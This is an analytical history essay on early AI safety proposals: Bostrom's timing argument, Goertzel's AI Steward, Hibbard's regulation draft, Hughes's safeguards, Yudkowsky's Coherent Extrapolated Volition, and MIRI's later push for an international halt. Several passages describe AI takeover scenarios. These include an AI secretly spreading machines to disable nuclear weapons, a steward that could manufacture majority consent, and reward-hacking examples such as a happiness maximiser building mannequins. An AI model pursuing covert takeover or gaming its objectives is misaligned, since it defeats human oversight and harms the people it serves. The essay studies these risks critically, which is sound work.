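Bostrom then made the model more realistic. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for this caution makes the best waiting time somewhat longer. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable ones. If effective treatments for ageing were on the way without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

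Bostrom argued that the best time for a pause is after developers can build the system but before they fully deploy it, because they can then test the system itself. He expected a few months or years to be enough in most cases, and summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky's controlled ascent also put the pause late, but relied on the AI to cooperate. Bostrom warned that a badly designed pause could push research into military programmes or less careful countries.

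He still advises combining speed with care, as he did in 2003, but his main reason to hurry is now ordinary death rather than nanotechnology. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait.

Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics objected that living people also care about their children and humanity's survival, which the paper leaves out by counting only their own years of life. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. In a preface to the paper, he said he had also planned to work out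 the best timing for minimising existential risk, but had put this off and might never do it.

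## Supervision by a global network or by governments

Bostrom left open who would carry out his plan to change the order in which technologies were developed. Three other people who expected superhuman machines had definite ideas about this. Ben Goertzel imagined an AI that would combine the thoughts of everyone on Earth and hold back the Singularity until most people agreed to it. Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had criticised the design of Friendly AI, wanted elected governments to regulate AI. The sociologist James Hughes did too, and he also wanted people to enhance themselves to keep up with the machines.

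### Transcension, Buddha and Big Brother

In his February 2004 essay, Goertzel borrowed the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick. A Transcension is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind caused by technology, however long it takes. A Singularity is a Transcension that happens quickly. If technology advanced at a steady pace, a Transcension might still come in 10,000 years, and nobody alive today would need to worry about it. Goertzel thought a Singularity extremely likely, but most of his argument applies to a Transcension at any speed.

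He did not know whether people could influence the result. What they do now might determine which of many futures follows, or every route might lead to the same one. Humanity might also join a realm that other minds already occupy. Aiming for a particular kind of Transcension makes sense only in the first case. In the other two, people can only decide whether to have one.

Goertzel saw two serious options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would be an AI with good values that was free to rewrite itself until it became vastly superintelligent. Big Brother would be an AI dictator designed for stability, which would keep the peace and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the Buddha, although he considered it riskier.

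### Happiness, growth and choice

The first value Goertzel proposed for the Buddha was happiness. He worried that a universe devoted to happiness alone might become a "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which life and intelligence no longer existed. He therefore added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

An AI that valued only happiness and growth would probably not preserve humanity. People are much less happy than a mind could be, and Goertzel wrote that we are "basically begging to be transcended". Such an AI could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive people and use their matter to make better minds. So he added a third value, choice, and called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under this principle, people may choose to be unhappy or to stagnate, and the AI has a reason to help them instead of replacing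 them.

How well this protects people depends on how much choice counts. Suppose, with invented scores, that the matter humanity uses produces 10 points of happiness and growth now and would produce 100 if an AI turned it into better minds. If choice counts for nothing, the AI should replace us. If respecting our wish to stay is worth 200 points, leaving us alone scores 210, so the AI should let us stay. But if it later finds a way to get 1,000 points from the same matter, it should replace us.

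Goertzel accepted this sort of risk. He refused to make choice an absolute rule, and when two beings' choices conflicted, he favored the one that led to more happiness and growth. A superhuman mind that wanted the Earth's matter would usually win such a dispute. He considered putting choice first, but feared that everyone might then retreat into private video games and never grow. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee people a continued life on Earth as it is. Although he said he would never act against his own species, he cared more about leaving a legacy of joy, growth and freedom than about whether the human race lasted for millions of years.

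He had a technical reason for preferring such abstract values. A self-improving AI rewrites itself many times, and he expected that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would not survive the rewrites. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would fail for a similar reason, because human ideas of goodness were too messy to last. Joy, growth and choice might last because he believed they were "attractors", patterns that many systems tend to settle into. This was a hunch, which he hoped to test on simple self-modifying programs. Even if he was right, an abstract principle may last partly because so many actions are compatible with it, so an AI could keep valuing growth but change its view of whether growth requires people.

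### An AI steward made of everyone's thoughts

Goertzel's more respectful name for Big Brother was the "Singularity Steward". Yudkowsky's Sysop would have let people become superintelligent while staying ahead of them, but Goertzel wanted the Steward to keep both humans and itself much as they were. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and depend on them for its survival. It would reduce disease and hunger, but increase its own intelligence only to meet an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Goertzel thought the Steward would be much easier to build than an AI that had to stay good while it rewrote itself.

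The Steward would search surveillance data for anyone developing dangerous technology. It might scan brains worldwide for thoughts of murder, molecular machines or self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of researchers determined to start a Singularity by themselves. Goertzel disliked the idea, but thought it might be the best option if nobody could work out in time what repeated self-improvement does to an AI.

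He imagined that people might otherwise live very well, in small city-states of like-minded citizens, free from want and able to devote themselves to mathematics, music and art. The Steward and a group of chosen scientists would slowly investigate the dangerous technologies. The Steward's permanent code would let it move towards a Transcension only if both it and the vast majority of people agreed.

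Goertzel expected that in practice a government or other power bloc would build the Steward to serve its own interests. To avoid this, he turned to the "Global Brain", the idea that computers and communication networks could join people and machines in a single mind. He called a mind made of other minds a "mindplex", and named his proposal the "Global Brain Singularity Steward Mindplex". A central AI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into ideas that no individual had had, and send these back to people, whose reactions would go into the next round. The AI and the public would together be the Steward. Vinge had imagined that a network might "wake up" along with its users, and Goertzel proposed making such a network the Steward.

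The essay does not explain how the AI would collect the thoughts, settle disagreements or treat people who did not want to take part. The arrangement also weakens the safeguard of majority consent, because an AI that supplies the ideas people think about before they decide can produce the majority it needs without breaking its rule. An AI that can read everyone's thoughts to learn what they want can also use that access to find rebels.

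Before anyone built the Steward, Goertzel wanted researchers to study AI below the human level as quickly as they safely could, then present their findings to the public and teach as many people as possible what was at stake. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, they should build the Steward. If it looked acceptable compared with the other dangers, they should build the Buddha as fast as possible, and in either case they should then hope for the best.

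He thought that developers who could not guarantee people's way of life had three options: to lie about it, to persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or to go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion. He hoped that a broad group of people would choose the AI's values, though he was unsure about the American-style democratic process that Hibbard favoured. But he felt responsible for keeping belief in God out of any AI, even though he thought most people would want to include it, and he did not say what he would do if the group chose to include it.

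### Hibbard's case for politics

Hibbard had started his argument with the Singularity Institute nine months earlier, in a critique of 9 May 2003. He objected mainly that the institute ignored politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had relied on the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to make AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The companies and governments that owned those computers, not researchers, would choose the AIs' values, and they would choose profit or political and military power. He believed that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force them to protect everyone's interests.

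He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". A company could claim to follow the guidelines while interpreting these words to suit itself.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the danger with an imaginary company, Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. The companions all connect to a central AI, which learns who influences whom and can predict which ideas will spread. Because its model of society is too complex for any human to understand, the chief executive cannot judge its plans and so tells it to maximise profits. The AI will then do anything profitable, however harmful, if it can avoid the legal consequences. An AI with a detailed model of its customers is enough to create this danger, without nanotechnology or a hard takeoff.

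Yudkowsky (2003) replied for the institute within a day. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he argued that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. Anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as personal gain. People without that understanding would lose control of whatever they built, so if they fought over its values, they were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people create an AI by brute force without understanding it.

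He also denied that officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. He could not himself write rules that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He was willing to leave AI that could not rapidly improve itself to ordinary politics.

The point about rules is the stronger part of this reply, because an inspector cannot catch a mistake that nobody knows how to recognise. The other part assumes that people who deeply understand minds will also be generous, but brilliant physicists have built weapons for their own governments, and many thought this was their duty.

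The argument continued for three weeks and turned to whether the public deserved a say. On 21 May Samantha Atkins wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty. In a note added to his critique, Hibbard compared the institute to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, saying that both claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

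In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how the institute could enforce its design without governments, and whether it meant to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had ended with an AI that secretly spread its machines around the world until it could disable nuclear weapons.

### Three policies and a draft law

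On 26 May 2003 Hibbard set out three policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy wanted. They could leave it alone, which he took to be the position of the institute and of most people on the SL4 list. Or they could allow it and regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible to enforce without stopping technological progress everywhere. He thought leaving AI alone would almost certainly produce an unsafe one, and he didn't think voters would tolerate that policy once machines began to surprise them. He called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives.

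One objection was that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could outspend everyone else on a safe project. The American federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year. Another objection was that some countries would not regulate. Hibbard admitted that this was disturbing, and hoped that democracy would keep spreading and that democracies would learn to cooperate before the Singularity. Democracy has not spread much since then, and by many measures it has declined.

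Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no one who had proposed regulating AI had been able to do this. Hibbard responded with a draft on 29 May, though he warned that he had no experience of law or politics. His draft applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Owners of harmless systems could apply for exemptions.

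He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project similar to the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the looser version, private projects could get licences, but would have to accept inspectors on their design teams and convince the inspectors that each design complied. Under either version, any chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when someone had linked it to many others and stop working if the owner had no inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would create an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites.

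This answered the challenge and anticipated later proposals to regulate AI by computing power, but a fixed limit soon goes out of date. By 2023, thirteen of the best graphics cards for video games could together exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hibbard himself imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. Each could perform a peak of about six billion operations a second, far too few for the chip rule to apply, but a million of them would together reach about six times the limit. He listed this among the "wild cards" that no plan could fully cover.

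### Would the machine make people happy?

Yudkowsky thought the rule itself was deadly. In a passage that Hibbard quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine trained to value signs of happiness could satisfy its measure with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or by building "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. If each happy face earned one point, one quintillion mannequins would score over 160 million times as much as six billion happy people. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace us, so no test beforehand would reveal the problem.

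Hibbard answered that this described a simple reflex, not intelligence. A baby starts with simple feelings about warmth, milk and smiles, but as it learns, these grow into a rich love for its mother. An intelligent machine would likewise learn that people are happy when they have loving families, good health, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction makes them miserable. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

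This shows that the machine would know what makes people happy, but not that it would care. It would know that mannequins have no feelings, but they would still earn it points. Human beings are not a reassuring example, since many take drugs they know will ruin their lives.

Yudkowsky repeated the objection with tiny pictures of smiley faces in place of the mannequins. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. His criticism was reasonable for this version, since a good recogniser would reject a crude drawing. But the AI would then look for whatever the recogniser did accept, and a living person on a permanent dose of euphoride might well pass.

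In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director, agreed that it could, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

By then Hibbard had changed his design, and in June 2006 he said he had moved beyond the built-in recognition of happy expressions. In his book, he proposed that an AI should learn human values statistically, from how people behave, and should judge each future from the viewpoint of people at a different time. A plan to drug everyone tomorrow would have to satisfy people as they are today, most of whom would be appalled. The book's title page lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the organisation he had criticised, as one of his two affiliations.

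He did not change his mind about politics. In the dialogue he said he worried more about an AI that served a few rich and powerful people than about one that escaped all control. Muehlhauser could not say which problem was harder. He suggested that governments might treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but feared this could start an arms race.

### Hughes's safeguards

Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued for democratic control at the Singularity Institute's own conference, the Singularity Summit, on 8 September 2007. In his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he agreed with his hosts that superhuman AI was likely and probably very dangerous. He thought Friendly AI was a good project but doubted that it was enough, because a machine could edit its own motives. He also expected AI to be very alien. In ten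 years of keeping a gecko, he said, he had never felt that they were communicating, though they shared much of their evolutionary history.

Hughes was less worried about a single AI in a laboratory than about something that might evolve on the internet. His example was the Storm Worm, malicious software then in the news, which had taken over as many as two million computers. When security researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines attacked them. Even software no more intelligent than a cockroach could do a lot of harm this way. Hughes wanted governments and security companies to extend their antivirus defences to detect and stop machines with a will of their own.

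This policing would have to be international. He pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which about forty countries agreed to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses, including supercomputers and encryption software. But the police would probably need powerful AI themselves, and he wondered how well they could control it, comparing them to a soldier trying to steer an elephant on a battlefield.

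Like Vinge, Hughes wanted people to amplify their own intelligence to stay ahead of machines. He answered Vinge's worry about aggressive instincts by suggesting that science might also reduce cruelty and violence in people. Because he expected machines to take over most jobs, he wanted rich countries to share the proceeds through a "social wage" for everyone.

He also wanted to license dangerous abilities. People need a licence to drive a car, and only governments may own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only governments should own the most powerful AIs. Some technologies might have to be banned. He proposed that machines that understood and fulfilled the duties of citizens should be able to own property and vote. Letting machines vote could undermine his other proposals, because a program can copy itself. After doubling 28 times, one AI would have become 268 million voters, more than the number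 of adults in the United States at the time.

Hughes offered little defense against a very fast takeoff. He joked that Singularitarians expected AI to reach godhood "in 3.5 seconds" and turn the whole planet into computers. He said that if that was possible, people would have to discuss how to prevent it.

### Who decides, and how much time they would have

| | Who supervises | Who decides | How slow AI must be |
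|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | A stable AI that combines everyone's thoughts | The AI and the vast majority of people, who must agree | Slow enough to build the Steward before anyone starts a runaway |
| Hibbard | A national regulator with inspectors | Voters, through elected governments | Years from the first intelligent machines to superintelligence |
| Hughes | Governments, security companies and international police | Voters, perhaps including machines | Slow enough for people to pass laws and enhance themselves, probably decades |

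Hibbard thought regulation would do more harm than good before the first breakthrough, so his plan needs time after it. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and superintelligence to follow years or decades later, since a machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. He conceded that in a fast takeoff any regulation would come too late. The United States took seventeen months after Hiroshima to put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. A law that took as long would come well in time for a ten-year takeoff but too late for a ten-day one. Hughes's plan needs even more time, because enhancing people's brains is slower than passing a law.

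Goertzel told the list that he expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and that this was not very reassuring. His Steward would have to stop a takeoff from starting, so his plan depends on how long people have beforehand. That time might be short. The Steward has to be more intelligent than people, and once one team can build such a machine, another may be able to build one without the limits on self-improvement, perhaps only months later.

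Wealthy organisations have so far developed AI over a period of years, as Hibbard expected, which has given governments at least some of the time his plan needed.

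## Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the retreat from speed

The safeguards that Goertzel, Hibbard and Hughes proposed would work only if AI developed slowly enough, but the Singularity Institute had at first wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Between 2002 and 2004 Yudkowsky concluded that his early plans would have killed everyone if they had succeeded, and he proposed a new aim for Friendly AI called Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). The institute still planned to build the first superintelligence itself, though two decades later it was asking governments to stop anyone from building one.

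### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that his early plans assumed the Singularity itself was "invulnerable". He had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he thought that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not really believe that he could fail, and he compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

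In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which he posted five days earlier, he traced the change to a science-fiction story he never finished. The story involved an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes, with no mind behind it. Until then he had thought mainly about the contrast between human intelligence and natural selection. This third example made him see that all three steer events into a small part of the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

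As long as Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence as a mind with goals, he could imagine it noticing that its goals were foolish. But a physical effect that makes every coin land heads has no way to judge whether heads is worth having, and a stronger version would only produce heads more reliably. He concluded that a superintelligence could steer the future anywhere, depending on the target its makers gave it. Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998 with his example of park benches.

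Yudkowsky then came to think that the AI he had designed in 1997, to the extent its design made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

He dated the realisation to late 2002, but said he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The date fits the mailing lists, where he was still saying in June 2002 that he had fixed every gap he knew of. In 2004 he gave an earlier date, writing that he made a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen and took until twenty, around 1999, to admit there was a problem. Both accounts can be true if he accepted the argument several years before he changed his plans.

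The change had two consequences for strategy. First, being more careful than everyone else was no longer enough. If building a safe AI requires solving ten problems, a team that has solved six will still kill everyone, even if its closest rival has solved only three. Second, a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. Yudkowsky had earlier argued for going ahead without full knowledge, but he could not judge how dangerous that was because he did not know what he was missing. He decided that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. That meant telling people "I'm not ready to write code", which he expected would lower his status among AI researchers.

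Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that this strategy would fail. He argued that Yudkowsky's small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so somebody else would probably build powerful AI first and the group's work would make no difference. Legg also doubted that anyone could solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design to work on. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate part to add to an AI, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in being first to a bad outcome.

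Nesov's reply is a good reason for a careful team to keep its precautions, but it doesn't make the team any more likely to finish first. Events have supported Legg on that point, since DeepMind and other large companies now build the most capable systems.

In 2004 the institute changed its conditions for starting an AI project but kept working toward one. In the May bulletin, Emerson announced that the institute would not begin any project that might threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. He also reported that the framework for the institute's AI was "close to completion", though the theory of Friendliness was not, and he advertised for programmers.

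### Two boxes and a diamond

That same month, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. Programmers had to keep an AI's goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, express the goal in a form that would not accidentally lead the AI to wipe out humanity, and choose something good for the AI to do. He thought the second was the hardest, and CEV was his answer to the third.

He introduced it with a story about a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses it is in box A and asks for that box, but you know it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. If you hand him box A, he gets what he asked for and is disappointed.

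Even if you know Fred's volition, you still have to decide how to act on it. You could advise him to change his mind, let him look inside, give him box B, or secretly move the diamond to box A. You could also let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He couldn't tell you how to program one. To learn how, he would have to study for years, and he would give up many of the beliefs he grew up with along the way. But his current wishes still bear on the question. For example, he would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

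Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to build a model of each person and predict what that person would want after four changes:

- **They knew more.** Fred would learn that the diamond is in box B.
- **They thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
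- **They were more like the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The model shows that he really acts out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. The AI therefore leaves the murder out of his volition.
- **They had grown up further together.** The AI would also predict how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

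Such predictions can fail in different ways, and Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust them.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable a person's volition is | The AI can say only that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the volition contradicts itself | You would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't |
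| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the volition to the person today | You would need years of education before the conclusion seemed obvious |

In the simple version of the diamond story, spread, muddle and distance are all low. Fred certainly wants the diamond, he has no conflicting wish, and he would agree at once if you showed him the inside of the box. His volition becomes muddled if he refuses to consider that he might be wrong, refuses to discuss what you should do in that case, and is still indignant when box A turns out to be empty. The hunter-gatherer's views on programming an AI are at a great distance. At the furthest distance, people could not make enough sense of their own volition to be annoyed by it.

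### When the AI would act

The AI would combine these predictions and act only where people's volitions agreed. Yudkowsky called this agreement "coherence" and did not intend it to be a simple majority vote. He wrote that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one among 60%, but he gave no formula for weighing such preferences.

He also wanted it to be easier for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI would not guess, but would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

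CEV was meant only as a starting point. Once the AI had a reasonable estimate of what humanity wanted, it would work out what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a different AI, a constitution, a legislature or something nobody had thought of. If people would not want a machine to act on their predicted wishes, the AI would switch itself off. Yudkowsky complained that everyone else who proposed moral principles for AI had left no way out if the principles were wrong.

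He had expected the text to stay current until late June, but it went out of date in two days. He realised that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of what he called a "Nice Place to Live". His rule that large changes need broad agreement suited a place to live, but in a starting procedure it might trap humanity in the programmers' first attempt. If changing any rule takes 90% agreement, for example, 85% of people cannot lower the threshold, however strongly they want to. He therefore decided that such rules did not necessarily belong in the starting procedure, and that the procedure might have to let a strong enough agreement replace it completely. The central idea did not change, though he warned that he might scrap it in 2005.

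### Keeping the programmers from taking over

Yudkowsky listed seven aims for the design. It should defend humans and their future, leave room for moral growth, help people, and not leave humanity wishing forever that the programmers had done something differently. The other three aims concerned power: the programmers should not hijack humanity's destiny, people should have no reason to fight over the design, and humanity should ultimately stay in charge.

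Yudkowsky thought a fixed list of principles would fail even if the AI followed it perfectly. If human psychology contains 245 drives and the programmers transfer only ten, the AI will ignore the other 235. It might protect everyone from harm but take away their liberty, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". Yudkowsky also wrote that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had wanted the engineers to decide.

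Yudkowsky wanted a design that opponents could accept, so he imagined that members of al-Qaeda were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt American values would be useless, because they would refuse. But you could advise them not to trust their present opinions, to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include the whole world. They would give the same advice to an American atheist in their position, and Yudkowsky tried to follow it himself.

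This works only for people who already suspect they may be badly wrong. A government that trusts its own values more than humanity's combined wishes still has a reason to build the first AI. Even a government that likes CEV has to believe that the programmers are really building it. Yudkowsky did not know whether two equally careful projects would agree on a design.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard considered CEV an improvement because it avoided the undefined words he had objected to in 2003. But he complained that it still discounted politics before the Singularity.

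### The Last Judge

The design might also work as its programmers intended and still produce something awful. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took effect and answer only yes or no.

The judge would have a hard job, because even a very good future would probably contain something that horrifies people today. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might then wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. A judge from 1800 could have vetoed two centuries of moral progress, but a judge who expects to be shocked may approve a real disaster. The judge would also rely on the AI for a picture of the future, which might be misleading if the AI were faulty.

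Yudkowsky had not decided whether the plan needed a judge, and he admitted that setting one up safely would be difficult. He was clearer about the programmers, writing that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could stop the AI at any time before the final decision, but they could not adjust a running CEV to get results they preferred.

If the programmers rejected the first result, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky thought they should have about three attempts in all, because with enough attempts they would be choosing the future themselves. Choosing among three outcomes gives someone about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), and choosing among sixteen gives four bits.

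### Would people's wishes agree?

When many readers asked how the AI would make people's wishes agree, Yudkowsky answered that it would not force them to. He expected more agreement than there is today because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also extended his 2001 argument about selfish wishes to hatreds, which he expected to cancel out while love for everyone added up. If people's wishes still disagreed too much, the AI might find that humanity did not want anything in the required sense, in which case it would stop.

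Stopping makes that AI safe, but it does not get humanity through the Singularity. In Yudkowsky's view, computers were getting faster and careless projects more dangerous, so a CEV that found no agreement would leave people with the same problem and less time to solve it.

People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of humanity cared about kindness. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets people do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The majority would lose nothing under this rule. He called this "a real possibility", but the only protection he offered was the Last Judge. He refused to write a bill of rights into the design, saying that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

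CEV also depends on a moral choice about whose wishes count. Yudkowsky started with the human beings then alive, who could decide later, without the chimpanzees' input, whether to include chimpanzees. He considered a system that would give each person his or her own wish, but rejected it as a starting point because it could not be undone. Nobody could impose a collective decision on people who were already independent, whereas a collective decision could still make everyone independent later. He also worried that an AI that followed a baby's wishes alone might turn it into a kind of superintelligent infant, because babies do not yet want to become adults.

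One questioner, Christian Rovner, objected that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to allow this. Samantha Atkins suggested that the wishes of a few unusually wise people might be a better guide than everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could identify wisdom only by consulting human judgements about it, and that programmers who supplied their own definition would be taking over the world indirectly. These replies explain why he preferred CEV to the alternatives, but he admitted that it was not neutral: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

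### Nobody knew how to build it

Yudkowsky stressed that the text described what he wanted, not how to achieve it. Anyone who tried to write CEV as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The AI would already have to be intelligent enough to predict billions of people, and its makers would have to know how to give it a goal it would keep. A model detailed enough to predict a person might also be conscious, in which case the AI would be creating and deleting people to consult them. Rougher models would avoid this but might introduce their own errors, and he told readers to ask him about the problem again in a year.

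Yudkowsky feared that people would enjoy arguing about humanity's wishes and neglect the technical work, so he charged for speculation on the SL4 list about what CEV would produce. A $10 donation to the institute bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. People could still point out flaws for free.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals. Nobody is in that position today, so CEV is now more a proposal for what to do after solving the harder problems than a plan for the first superintelligence.

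### From building AI to opposing it

The institute spent most of the next two decades on those problems. It concentrated on building a community of people interested in them until 2012, and then on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 it shifted its focus to more practical engineering research. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, quotes Nate Soares's December 2020 verdict that the engineering push had "largely failed".

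In 2023 the institute turned to policy and public communication. It had lost hope that researchers would find a technical solution in time. After the success of ChatGPT, it also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had expected. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a wide audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose what a modern AI will want, because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They compare training to evolution, which favored humans who ate nourishing food but left them liking sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, they argue, an AI might come to want things that only looked like its makers' goals during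 training. If it became superintelligent, it would use the Earth for those things, and people would die. Yudkowsky had once treated superintelligence as humanity's escape from nanotechnology, but he and Soares now wanted governments to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

Lawfare's review objected that the thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters because weaker AIs might give people warnings to learn from, or help with the research. But uncertainty about these questions is not very reassuring if everyone could die.

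MIRI now holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. The halt its researchers have worked out in detail is narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together are worth roughly $500,000, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the banned level,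 so small groups could not easily reach it in secret.

The agreement's control of the chip supply partly answers Yudkowsky's old objection that a slowdown would hold back democracies before it held back rogue states. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so inspectors would have only a few places to watch. Better algorithms could let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, so the agreement also restricts some research. Those restrictions would be much harder to check, because researchers don't need a factory to work on an algorithm.

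The agreement would also allow sanctions against anyone trying to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks. A project like the one Yudkowsky planned in 1999, ready to move abroad to escape a ban, might become a target. CEV would have consulted everyone alive, but under the agreement two governments would make the main decisions, each with a veto.

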